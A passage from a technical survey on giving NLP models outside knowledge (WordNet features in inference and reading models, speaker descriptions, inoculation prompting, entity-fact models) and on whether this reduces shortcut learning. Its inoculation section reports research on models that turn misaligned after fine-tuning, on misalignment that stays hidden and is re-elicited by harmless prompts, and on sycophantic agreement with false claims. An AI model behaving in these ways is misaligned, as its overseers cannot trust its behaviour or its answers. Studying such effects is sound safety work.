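| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| All fourteen categories | | 8,193 | 65.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

ESIM had learned some of these relations from SNLI. Its accuracy was 40.2% when no contradictory training example had one of the two words in its premise and the other in its hypothesis, 91.4% after five to nine such examples, and 98.5% after a hundred or more. A dictionary entry can replace those examples, which fits KIM's large gains on countries and nationalities. Ordinary word vectors help little there because words like "Mexico" and "Peru" appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. The model whose vectors stayed fixed in training made the most mistakes on the most similar words.

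KIM gained only four points in the category taken directly from WordNet's antonyms. This is evidence against the explanation that KIM did well because the test and the model use the same dictionary.

WordNet relates the planets to one another, since the rule got all 60 pairs right, but KIM got only three right, and ESIM, which has no dictionary, got two. KIM may have received no relation for many of these pairs, because its definition of co-hyponyms is narrower than the rule's, which accepts a more distant common ancestor. Planets are also rare in SNLI, which may be another cause.

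### Ruling out a bias towards one label

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that always answers "contradiction" would therefore score 87.4%, more than ESIM, KIM or the WordNet rule. Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set as a main evaluation for this reason. A model could gain twenty points on it just by answering "contradiction" more often.

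The category scores show that KIM did more than shift indiscriminately towards "contradiction", which would have ruined its synonym score. On synonyms, it scored less than eight points below ESIM. On the other pairs, nearly all of which are contradictions, KIM's accuracy works out at about 82%, compared with 61% for ESIM.

ESIM's score in the synonym row probably came from treating word overlap as a sign of entailment. The sentences in each pair share all but one word, so a model that does this will get the synonyms right and many of the contradictions wrong. Glockner and colleagues suspect that overlap, rather than any grasp of synonymy, explains the high synonym scores of the models without WordNet. In that respect, the challenge set does test knowledge against the overlap cue. KIM's answers matched the knowledge more often, but it may still have relied on overlap for pairs that WordNet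 doesn't cover, and its planet score gives no reason to think otherwise.

### A fixed bonus for related words

KIM's additions fit the design of ESIM and don't transfer easily to other models. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, kept only the bonus in the attention score, which any model with attention can use. Their models are transformers, the family to which BERT belongs. A transformer runs several attention mechanisms, or heads, in parallel, and each head has its own way of scoring pairs of words. Li and Sethy assigned one WordNet relation to each of five heads:

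scoreₕ(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *b* *B*ₕ(*i*, *j*)

The vectors *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are head *h*'s versions of the two words, *d* is the length of each vector, and *B*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the words have that head's relation and 0 otherwise. The offset *b* is a constant, so the method adds no learned parameters here. Later layers can distinguish the relations by which head responded.

Li and Sethy report results with *b* = 10, which is a very large offset. If a word has ten others to attend to, all with equal scores, each gets 10% of the weight. An offset of 1 would raise a related word's share to 23%. An offset of 10 raises it to 99.96%, so in practice the head attends only to related words whenever there are any.

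They tried this in two models. One first reads the two sentences separately and then aligns them, and the other reads both as a single sequence. The table gives the results on Glockner and colleagues' challenge set after training on SNLI, with the share of entailments and of contradictions that each model labelled correctly. The first row shows the results of always giving the same answer.

| Model | All pairs | Entailments | Contradictions |
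|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 87.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Separate reading | 48.2% | 98% | 41% |
| Separate reading, with WordNet | 81.3% | 92% | 80% |
| Single sequence | 41.4% | 85% | 35% |
| Single sequence, with WordNet | 58.0% | 83% | 55% |

Li and Sethy say that their gain comes mainly from contradictions, and the table supports this. In the model that reads the sentences separately, accuracy rose by 39 points on contradictions and fell by 6 on entailments. As with KIM, the small loss on entailments means that the model was distinguishing the classes. All four models did badly on neutral pairs, but the set has only 47 of them, so this hardly affects the overall score.

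The rise from 48.2% to 81.3% overstates the effect of WordNet, because the two models differ in depth. The model without WordNet has three reading layers and three aligning layers, while the model with it has one reading layer and four aligning layers. A fairer comparison uses two models that each have one reading layer, two aligning layers and 8.9 million parameters. Here WordNet still produced a large gain of 25 points on the challenge set, from 54.1% to 79.4%, and raised the score on the ordinary SNLI test from 87.2% to 88.5%.

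### Removing WordNet after training

Li and Sethy also varied when the offsets were present, which shows whether WordNet changed what the model learned or only supplied answers when the model was used.

| Offsets present in | Ordinary SNLI test | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 88.5% | 81.3% |
| Training only | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| Test only | 84.6% | 51.0% |
| Neither | 87.4% | 48.2% |

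Offsets added only at test time barely help, because the later layers have not learned to use them. When Li and Sethy removed the offsets after training, accuracy on the challenge set fell by 24 points. If training with WordNet had made the model rely less on word overlap in general, it should have kept more of the gain.

The nine points that seem to remain (57.2% against 48.2%) may reflect a lasting change in the model, but the difference in depth between the models could also account for them. The fall from 81.3% isn't a reliable measure of lost knowledge, because the same model lost nine points on the ordinary SNLI test. Replacing the true relations with random ones would show how much of the loss comes from the missing content, but Li and Sethy did not try this.

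### Do the old cues still matter?

None of the results so far shows that a model stopped using giveaway words in the hypothesis. Each hypothesis in Glockner and colleagues' set is a copy of the premise with one word changed, so the habits of SNLI's crowdworkers should have little effect on it. Gururangan and colleagues released their "hard" SNLI and MNLI examples as test sets in 2018, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and Sethy report scores on them.

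In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) came closest to measuring KIM's reliance on such cues. They swapped the premise and hypothesis in the SNLI test set. Contradiction holds in both directions, so a contradictory pair should keep its label, but the swap puts the crowdworker's sentence, with any giveaway words, in the premise's place. ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 86.1% to 70.1%, while KIM's fell only from 84.5% to 79.6%.

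This is some evidence that KIM relied less on the wording of the hypothesis. However, antonymy and co-hyponymy hold in both directions, so KIM's extra features work equally well after the exchange. These features could have kept its score up even if KIM used the cues in the wording as much as ESIM did when those cues were available. DGA, which doesn't use WordNet, also lost only six points, although it started lower, at 71.1%.

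On neutral pairs the order reversed, with KIM losing 10.6 points and ESIM 8.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that WordNet might have introduced new spurious signals for neutral pairs. They also offer a more benign explanation, that some neutral pairs change their label when the two sentences are swapped. For example, "I bought books" leaves open whether "I bought 5 books" is true, but the second sentence entails the first.

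They also ran both models on the stress tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). One test requires knowledge of opposites. Others add an irrelevant phrase to ordinary MNLI pairs without changing the correct label. One such phrase, "and false is not true", contains a negation word. The figures are for models trained on MNLI and tested on genres seen in training.

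| Test | Change to the pair | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its WordNet antonym | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 45.2% | 51.4% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 57.4% | 54.2% |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 45.0% | 47.3% |

The contrast between the first row and the rest separates the two claims about knowledge better than any other result on KIM. KIM gained 66 points where the answer depended on a fact in WordNet, but its score changed by only +6, −3 and +2 points where the difficulty was an irrelevant cue. Chen and colleagues had measured about 77% for both models on ordinary MNLI pairs, so a meaningless phrase containing "not" still lowered KIM's accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points.

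Even the antonym row needs caution, because Naik and colleagues drew the antonyms from WordNet, the source of KIM's features, and every correct answer in that test is "contradiction". *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) describes how such a test can mislead. Three models without WordNet, including ESIM, seemed to perform well when the experimenters swapped antonyms between the two sentences. Further tests showed that the models were insensitive to the swap, which didn't reduce their accuracy because the right answer was "contradiction" before and after.

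In a last experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed the contradictory and neutral pairs in the training data to break the link between the label and the words of the hypothesis. With all of these pairs reversed, KIM's score on the negation test fell from 51.4% to 38.9%, while ESIM's fell only from 45.2% to 43.0%. They take a large change in score as a sign that a model depends on the wording. A weakness of this measure is that the entailed pairs stayed in their original order, so a model could now recognise them by the position of the crowdworker's sentence.

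### Chains of relations in reading comprehension

A similar method works for answering questions about a text. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, built KAR (Knowledge Aided Reader) for SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. In one example, the question is in which "borough" the garment business is prominent, but the paragraph mentions only Brooklyn. WordNet links the two words because Brooklyn is a borough.

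Some useful links take more than one step. Keratin is a substance in feathers, feathers are part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird, so a chain of three relations connects "keratin" to "parrot". Let *S*(*w*) be the synonym sets that contain the word *w*, and let *S*⁺(*u*, *κ*) be all the sets that one can reach from those of *u* in at most *κ* steps. KAR treats *u* as connected to *w* if

*S*⁺(*u*, *κ*) ∩ *S*(*w*) ≠ ∅

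When *κ* = 0, a word connects only to its synonyms. KAR keeps only the positions of the connected words. It discards the type of relation, which was the most useful part of the knowledge in KIM.

The connections affect attention in two ways. Before matching the question with the paragraph, KAR gives each word a summary of the paragraph words connected to it. The summary is an average whose weights depend on the context, so the model can learn to ignore the link between "bank" and "waterside" in a sentence about a bank manager. Later, each word in the paragraph attends only to the paragraph words connected to it.

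More links are not always better. Wang and Jiang varied *κ* and measured the F1 score, which reflects the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| *κ* | Connections per word | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 5.58 | 83.8 |

Performance peaks at three steps. Beyond that, the growing share of useless links outweighs the benefit of the useful ones. Scores vary by only about two points across the settings, and Wang and Jiang report them only for ordinary questions, so the best setting for misleading text could be different.

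The misleading text came from adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One question is about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a leading model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

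To make such a sentence, a program alters the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with WordNet antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then invents an answer of the right type and combines it with the altered question into a statement, which crowdworkers correct. The harder version, AddSent, tries several of these sentences on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The easier version, AddOneSent, picks a sentence at random. Across sixteen models, AddSent cut the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent.

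These tests come closer to measuring reliance on a cue than the one-word challenge set does. As the cue, Jia and Liang add a sentence that shares words with the question but doesn't change the correct answer. When the four models they studied closely went wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

The table compares KAR with two rivals. The second row shows KAR with ordinary attention in place of the WordNet versions, and its scores are calculated from the drops that Wang and Jiang report (4.2, 7.8 and 9.1 points).

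| Model | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| KAR with ordinary attention | 80.7 | 52.3 | 63.2 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.3 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 |

KAR scored best on both adversarial sets among the six models Wang and Jiang compared. Reinforced Mnemonic Reader scored within two points of KAR on AddSent without using WordNet, so other features of a model's design also matter.

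The second row is more informative about WordNet. KAR's special attention added 7.8 points on AddSent, but it also added 4.2 on ordinary questions, so that much of the gain is unrelated to the misleading sentence. KAR's score fell by about 25 points on AddSent with WordNet and 28 without it, and by about 13 and 18 on AddOneSent. This suggests that WordNet modestly reduced KAR's reliance on the cue, in addition to improving its performance generally.

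Even the modest reduction may not come from WordNet's content. KAR lets each word in the paragraph attend to only about two others, and this restriction alone might reduce the effect of a stray sentence at the end. Testing a version with the same number of random links would show whether it does, but Wang and Jiang don't report one.

Jia and Liang retrained a model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. KAR was trained only on ordinary SQuAD, so its gain can't come from learning to do this.

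### The same relations learned from text

A model can also learn how words are related from ordinary text. For *pair2vec*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 96 million Wikipedia sentences to represent pairs of words by the phrases that join them. Phrases such as "neither hot nor cold" and "too hot or too cold" mark the two adjectives as opposites. The network gives a pair and a phrase similar vectors if they occur together more often than they would by chance. It can then represent pairs that WordNet doesn't link directly, such as "bronze" and "statue".

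They added these vectors to ESIM at the comparison step, where KIM uses its WordNet features. When the models were trained on both SNLI and MNLI, ESIM scored 77.0% on the one-word challenge set, KIM scored 87.7%, and ESIM with pair2vec scored 92.9%. On AddSent, pair2vec raised another model's F1 score from 42.6 to 49.7, about the same gain as KAR got from its WordNet attention.

On SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions, pair2vec added 2.8 points. Replacing each pair vector with the difference between the two words' ordinary vectors, to test whether any extra input would do, left a gain of only 0.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the relations learned from the joining phrases.

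BERT is pretrained to predict missing words in a much larger body of text. Li and Sethy fine-tuned it on SNLI and tested it on the one-word challenge set. Without WordNet, it scored 91.1%, with 96% of the entailments and 91% of the contradictions right. With their WordNet offsets in its first three layers, it scored 94.1%, matching the estimated human score, while its score on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 90.5% to 90.1%. When they added MNLI to the training data, it scored 93.2% on the challenge set without WordNet and 93.9% with it, so the benefit of WordNet shrank from 3 points to 0.7.

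Pretraining had thus supplied most of the word knowledge that had raised a small model's score by 25 points, but it had not removed the shortcuts. Chien and Kalita had already found that BERT relied on repeated words. *HypoNLI* (2020) found that BERT and two later pretrained models, XLNet and RoBERTa, were also vulnerable to examples in which words in the hypothesis that usually give away the label point to the wrong one.

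## Descriptions of the speaker or the cue in the input

Ostapenko and colleagues studied code-switching, in which a speaker changes from one language to another. These changes depend on who is speaking, so a dictionary can't help to predict them. In one of their examples, a native Spanish speaker talks in Spanish to a native English speaker, who starts a reply in English but switches to Spanish for "el actor". The second speaker switches to accommodate the first, which is hard to predict from the words of the dialogue alone. The researchers therefore put a short description of each speaker before the dialogue, without changing the model's architecture.

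### Predicting when bilingual speakers switch

The data comes from the Bangor Miami corpus, 56 transcribed conversations in mixed English and Spanish, most of them between two people. The model takes one to five earlier utterances, plus the current one up to a certain word, and predicts whether the next word will be in the other language. Switches made up half of the training examples but only about a quarter of the test examples. No conversation appeared in both training and test.

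The speakers had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The descriptions cover six attributes: age group, gender, the main language of the speaker's country of origin, preferred language, how often the speaker switches, and who spoke first. Ostapenko and colleagues wrote them in three forms:

- List strings the attributes together with commas. The entry for a speaker labelled ASH includes "older, female, from Spanish speaking country" and "rarely switches languages".
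- Sentence gives the same facts as prose, so ASH becomes "a middle-aged woman from a Spanish speaking country" who likes both languages equally.
- Partner starts with what the speakers share. ASH and JAC are both middle-aged, come from a Spanish-speaking country and like both languages. It then gives the differences: ASH is a woman who rarely switches, and JAC is a man who never does.

They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, ten times for each form and length of dialogue. Each row of the table except the first averages 40 training runs. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

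| Description | Test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Switches identified | Non-switches identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no switch" | 74.8% | | 0% | 100% |
| None | 72.0% | 2.95 | 80% | 69% |
| List | 79.7% | 1.13 | 69% | 83% |
| Sentence | 79.5% | 1.31 | 70% | 83% |
| Partner | 79.4% | 1.50 | 67% | 83% |

The descriptions raised accuracy by more than seven points and roughly halved the spread between runs. Without them, the model did worse than a program that always answers "no switch", probably because the balanced training data led it to predict switches too often.

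The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since models with descriptions missed more of the real switches. On a test with equal numbers of switches and non-switches, List would have raised accuracy only from about 75% to 76%. Most of the 7.7-point gain is therefore due to predicting "switch" less often, and a model without descriptions might have achieved much of it with a higher confidence threshold for predicting a switch.

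The descriptions helped most when the model was given little dialogue. With one earlier utterance, they raised accuracy from 69.5% to 78.8%, and with five, from 74.2% to 79.7%. A longer dialogue already reveals some of the speakers' habits. This fits the idea that knowledge can help by directly giving the model information that a cue conveys only indirectly.

### Favourite foods, pets and height

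As a control, Ostapenko and colleagues invented irrelevant descriptions of each speaker's favourite food and weather, pets and height. With five earlier utterances, models given these descriptions scored 61.4% in the Sentence form and 62.1% in the Partner form. In the same setting, models scored 74.2% with no description and about 79.5% with the true ones. The gain therefore can't come just from having extra text at the start of the input. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that random facts generally helped other models as much as aligned facts did.

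It is less clear that irrelevant descriptions do harm by misleading the model. The control runs' scores had a standard deviation of 17 to 19 points, which suggests that some runs failed altogether. For example, a model that always answers "switch" scores 25.2%. If two runs in ten did this and the other eight scored about 71%, the average and standard deviation would be close to those reported.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, may be responsible. Ostapenko and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for the models with speaker descriptions and 0.00001 for those without, and too high a rate can make fine-tuning fail. Alternatively, the invented facts may have become a new cue. There were only about 34 training conversations, so describing a speaker as a tall cat owner could identify one of them, and the model could memorise how often the speakers in that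 conversation switched languages.

The different learning rates also weaken the main comparison, because without a baseline trained at the higher rate, we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy and stability comes from the descriptions. The differences are highly statistically significant, but the significance test compares training runs on the same eleven or so test conversations, so it doesn't establish that the gain would be as large with other speakers.

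### Which phrases changed the prediction

To see what the models used, Ostapenko and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from the model's representation of the input. If *z* is the probability of the class that the model originally chose, the score of a phrase is

*r* = *C* |*z*(without the phrase) − *z*(full input)|

where *C* is −1 if removing the phrase changes the prediction and 1 if it does not. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses a two-way choice and scores −0.2, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 scores 0.2.

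Preferred language and switching habits had the most influence, followed by country of origin and speaking order. Gender almost never mattered. In examples with a switch, models with descriptions relied most on the words closest to the switch, while models without them also relied on phrases much earlier in the dialogue. Most of the models with descriptions shared the same most influential phrases, compared with about 40% of those without.

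These are plausible things to rely on, but the analysis doesn't test the hypothesis that speaker information steers models away from spurious correlations. Thirty models can agree because they all learned the same shortcut. Ostapenko and colleagues inferred the reduced reliance from better accuracy, steadier training and sensible-looking phrases, without naming a spurious cue, changing it and measuring the effect on the prediction.

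One of the attributes is also very close to the label. A model given the fact that JAC never switches languages can predict "no switch" for JAC without understanding the dialogue. This information is legitimate and should carry over to new conversations, but using it is different from learning to understand the dialogue better.

The gain doesn't depend on that attribute alone. Retraining without it lowered validation accuracy from 78.9% to 77.8% in the Partner form but raised it from 78.2% to 78.9% in the Sentence form. Removing the preferred language lowered accuracy by 2.0 points in the Partner form and 0.5 in the Sentence form. Each test removed only one attribute, so the remaining ones could have supplied some of the same information.

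### Personal data and demographic prompting

A system that uses such descriptions has to collect personal data. Ostapenko and colleagues recommend collecting it only with the user's consent, encrypting it, and training models on people's own devices so that their data never goes to a central server. They also warn that an attacker might reconstruct training data from a model.

Stereotyping is harder to prevent. The researchers chose code-switching partly because it is a safer subject for an experiment than a topic like hate speech. They can't guarantee that such models would be free of harmful social biases in other tasks. Even in code-switching, a description of the speaker can mislead. Someone born in a Spanish-speaking country may have grown up speaking English, and people's preferences change over time. If a model treats a group's tendency as a fact about each member, it is using the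 description as a spurious cue.

Later work has mostly tested demographic prompting, in which the prompt gives a person's age, gender, education or similar attributes and the model predicts how that person would label a text. The evidence that this helps is weak. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on five tasks, without training them to use the attributes. Adding attributes mostly made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model or slightly lowered its scores, although it raised the F1 score for politeness by about three points. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores rose slightly on intimacy, politeness and sentiment but fell on safety and offensiveness. Listing the attributes also worked less well than describing them in full sentences.

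*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that including more attributes can reduce agreement with human labels. It also cites earlier findings that demographic cues rarely bring models closer to people's judgements of politeness and offensiveness, and that individuals often differ more than demographic groups do. If so, even a model that has learned accurate group averages will often be wrong about a particular person.

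These results are consistent with the code-switching study. Ostapenko and colleagues trained their models on examples that connected the attributes to the label, and the attributes that mattered most were about language use. Gender, a standard item in demographic prompts, had almost no influence there either. A description seems most likely to help when it includes information directly relevant to the task, and the developer has to know the task well enough to choose that information.

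### Naming the cue during training

A description can also identify the cue. In October 2025, two groups published a method called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that names or requests the unwanted behaviour. The training answers stay the same, and the developer leaves the sentence out when using the model. If the added sentence already makes the model show the behaviour found in the training answers, training is less likely to make that behaviour the model's default.

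In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The Spanish sentence also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

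In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation. They used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4, and selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, such as "food, service", which made the cue easy to find. The correlation was reversed in the test set, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

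They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with six versions of the added sentence, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". They tested each model with an ordinary prompt, averaged the results of at least ten training runs, and weighted each sentiment score equally when computing accuracy. The best sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on data with the correlation rather than data without it. After normal training, a warning at test time that any review can score from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" made only a small difference, and all six sentences did substantially better.

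Describing the correlation worked better than instructing the model to give ambiance reviews higher scores, and naming the ambiance *category* worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". Stating the exact scores for each group worked slightly worse than saying that one group scored higher.

They also tried sentences that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size. These did much worse than sentences about ambiance, so the content of the added sentence mattered. This control is easier to interpret than the invented speaker descriptions because the sentences differ only in the concept they name. Inoculation still did significantly better than the alternatives in a further experiment where food was the cue and the prompts did not list the topics.

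This is stronger evidence about a shortcut than the code-switching study provides, because the experimenters chose the cue and reversed its link to the label. But the setting is artificial, with a single known cue that was perfectly linked to high or low scores. Human-written datasets such as SNLI have many weaker cues, which a developer would first have to find and describe.

### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

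Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical account. Let *T*(*M*, *C*) be the strength of a trait in model *M* when the prompt provides context *C*. The original model is *M*₀, the ordinary context is *C*₀, and *C*ₛ is the context with the added sentence. If the training data rewards the trait up to level *T*\*, training with the added sentence changes the trait in the ordinary context by

Δ*T* = *k* (*T*\* − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ))

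The factor *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over from one context to the other.

Suppose the original model's reliance on ambiance is 10 on a scale of 100, and the data rewards a reliance of 100. If the added sentence raises the original model's reliance to 80, training only adds 20. With *k* = 1, the finished model's reliance in the ordinary context is 10 + 20 = 30. A sentence about shoe size leaves the starting level at 10, so training adds 90 and the finished model's reliance is 100.

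The formula predicts that the best sentences are those that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between how strongly a sentence produced the behaviour before training and how well it worked was 0.90. Some of that correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences, because the calculation includes neutral sentences and ones about the wrong concept. It is less informative about which of two relevant sentences will work better.

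A second experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that the method depends on what the model has already learned. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after this training. The added sentence only briefly describes the pattern in the data, so the model must already have learned what that description implies.

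The formula also implies that a sentence that produces a wanted trait along with the unwanted one will suppress both. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with prompts that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, since playful answers tend to be warm. When the two traits were playfulness and brevity, inoculating against brevity left nearly all the playfulness. Negation in SNLI seems closer to the first case. "Not" is a cue for contradiction, but it also changes what a sentence means, so a prompt about negation might weaken the model's use of both the cue and the meaning.

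### Suppressed but still available

Some of the apparent benefit may come from training with any fixed sentence that is missing at test time. The model can learn to behave as trained only when the sentence is present, so everything it learned, good and bad, is weaker without it. Riché and Warncke examined seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). Varying the wording of the added sentence restored the wanted trait in the ordinary context but also brought back more of the unwanted one. The effect can't explain the whole restaurant result, because fixed sentences about food or shoe size did much worse there.

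The shortcut also remains in the model. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model at test time that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment, its accuracy fell. This matters for a chatbot, whose users can type anything, but hardly at all for a sentiment classifier with a fixed prompt.

Most later work on this problem concerns harmful behaviour, which developers mainly use inoculation to prevent. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. In their own experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports, which can make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects too. After inoculation, 32% of its answers to general questions were still misaligned when the prompt contained the training sentence or something close to it. When they instead used a new token that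 users can't type, and removed it before testing, the figure fell to 0.1%. Their analysis suggests that the token hides the behaviour without deleting it.

Prompts other than the original sentence can also trigger the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, inoculated while training on insecure code, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted this less well. A test for a shortcut that uses one neutral prompt may therefore miss contexts in which the model still uses the cue.

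A partial remedy is to mix in clean examples, whose answers lack the unwanted trait, under other prompts, some of which negate the inoculation sentence. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), leaving out the examples with negated prompts made the trait appear more often where it should not. The remedy requires clean data, which a developer with a badly skewed dataset may not have.

Another approach is for the developer to describe both the intended rule and the misleading one in words, and to use both descriptions in the training objective. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) does this for tasks with too few labelled examples to tell the two rules apart. Like inoculation, this approach works only if someone can identify the misleading rule in advance.

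Suppressing a shortcut also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined models that learn to agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer has to reject the user's wrong number and give the right one, and inoculation rarely produced one. Wichers and colleagues had earlier reported less agreement with wrong answers on a similar task, which is an easier standard to meet. The restaurant task was more favourable because Llama 3 could already recognise a good or bad review from its words. A model that doesn't know that northern Canada is cold would have nothing comparable to use in place of word overlap.

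## Entity facts in pretrained models, and the random-knowledge test

A model can also lack facts about entities. In *ERNIE*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) give the example of a sentence stating that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. Labelling Dylan as both a songwriter and an author requires knowing that the first title is a song and the second a book. Without these facts, a model can only guess from patterns in its training data, such as which label most often goes with "wrote".

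A system that supplies such facts first finds the words that name an entity, here "Blowin' in the Wind". It then picks the matching entry in a knowledge base, choosing the song over anything else with the same title. This step is called entity linking, and ERNIE uses TAGME for it, an existing program that links phrases to Wikipedia pages. The system then fetches the facts stored under that entry, for example that it is a song and that Dylan composed it, and merges them with the text. A linking mistake is hard to correct later because the system fetches true facts about the wrong thing.

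### Three ways to merge facts with text

ERNIE represents each entity as a vector. Zhang and colleagues used TransE, a method that gives every entity and relation a vector such that, for each triple,

subject + relation ≈ object

For the triple (Blowin' in the Wind, composer, Bob Dylan), the song's vector plus the vector for "composer" should be close to Dylan's vector. These vectors were trained on about 24 million Wikidata triples covering 5 million entities.

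ERNIE has twelve layers, like the version of BERT it extends. The first six process only the text. Each of the last six combines the vector *w* of the first token in a mention with the vector *e* of the linked entity:

*h* = *σ*(*W*₁*w* + *W*₂*e* + *b*)

The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offset *b* are learned, and *σ* is a fixed non-linear function. The layer then uses *h* to compute new vectors for the token and the entity. If a token has no linked entity, the layer omits the term *W*₂*e*.

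To teach ERNIE to use the entity vectors, Zhang and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia with an extra task. They hid 15% of the links, and the model had to work out which of the sentence's entities belonged to which words. They changed another 5% of the links to random entities so that the model would learn to cope with linking errors.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, instead inserted the facts into the sentence as words. In their example, a sentence about Tim Cook's visit to Beijing becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". Read as ordinary text, this is garbled. K-BERT therefore treats the added words as branches of the original sentence. It numbers both "CEO" and "is" as the third word, since each follows "Cook". It also restricts attention by adding a matrix *M* to the scores:

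softmax((*QK*ᵀ + *M*) / √*d*)

The product *QK*ᵀ holds the usual attention scores, and *d* is the length of the vectors. An entry of *M* is 0 if two words are on the same branch. Otherwise it is −∞, which sets the attention between them to zero. "Apple" can therefore change the representation of "Cook" but not that of "China". It can affect K-BERT's classification vector only through "Cook".

When Liu and colleagues removed these restrictions and let all words attend to one another, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT at choosing the best answers to legal questions. K-BERT needs no special pretraining, because it uses the knowledge base only during fine-tuning and afterwards.

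Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *K-ADAPTER*, trained facts into the model by freezing RoBERTa's 355 million weights and attaching an adapter with about 42 million. They trained the adapter on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences matched to Wikidata triples, to predict which of 430 relations held between two entities. The finished model doesn't look facts up, so it needs no entity linking when in use. Few later systems copied this design. A survey of 26 papers by Fichtl, Vladika and Groh (2024), *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*, lists only three others, and smaller adapters inside each layer are more common.

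The table gives some of the gains the developers reported, as F1 scores. The Open Entity task is to identify an entity's type, and the FewRel and TACRED tasks are to identify the relation between two entities. The remaining tasks are to find medical or financial names in Chinese text.

| Method | Task | Original model | With knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Open Entity | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| ERNIE | FewRel | 84.9 | 88.3 |
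| ERNIE | TACRED | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| K-BERT | Medical names | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| K-BERT | Financial names | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| K-Adapter | Open Entity | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| K-Adapter | TACRED | 71.3 | 71.9 |

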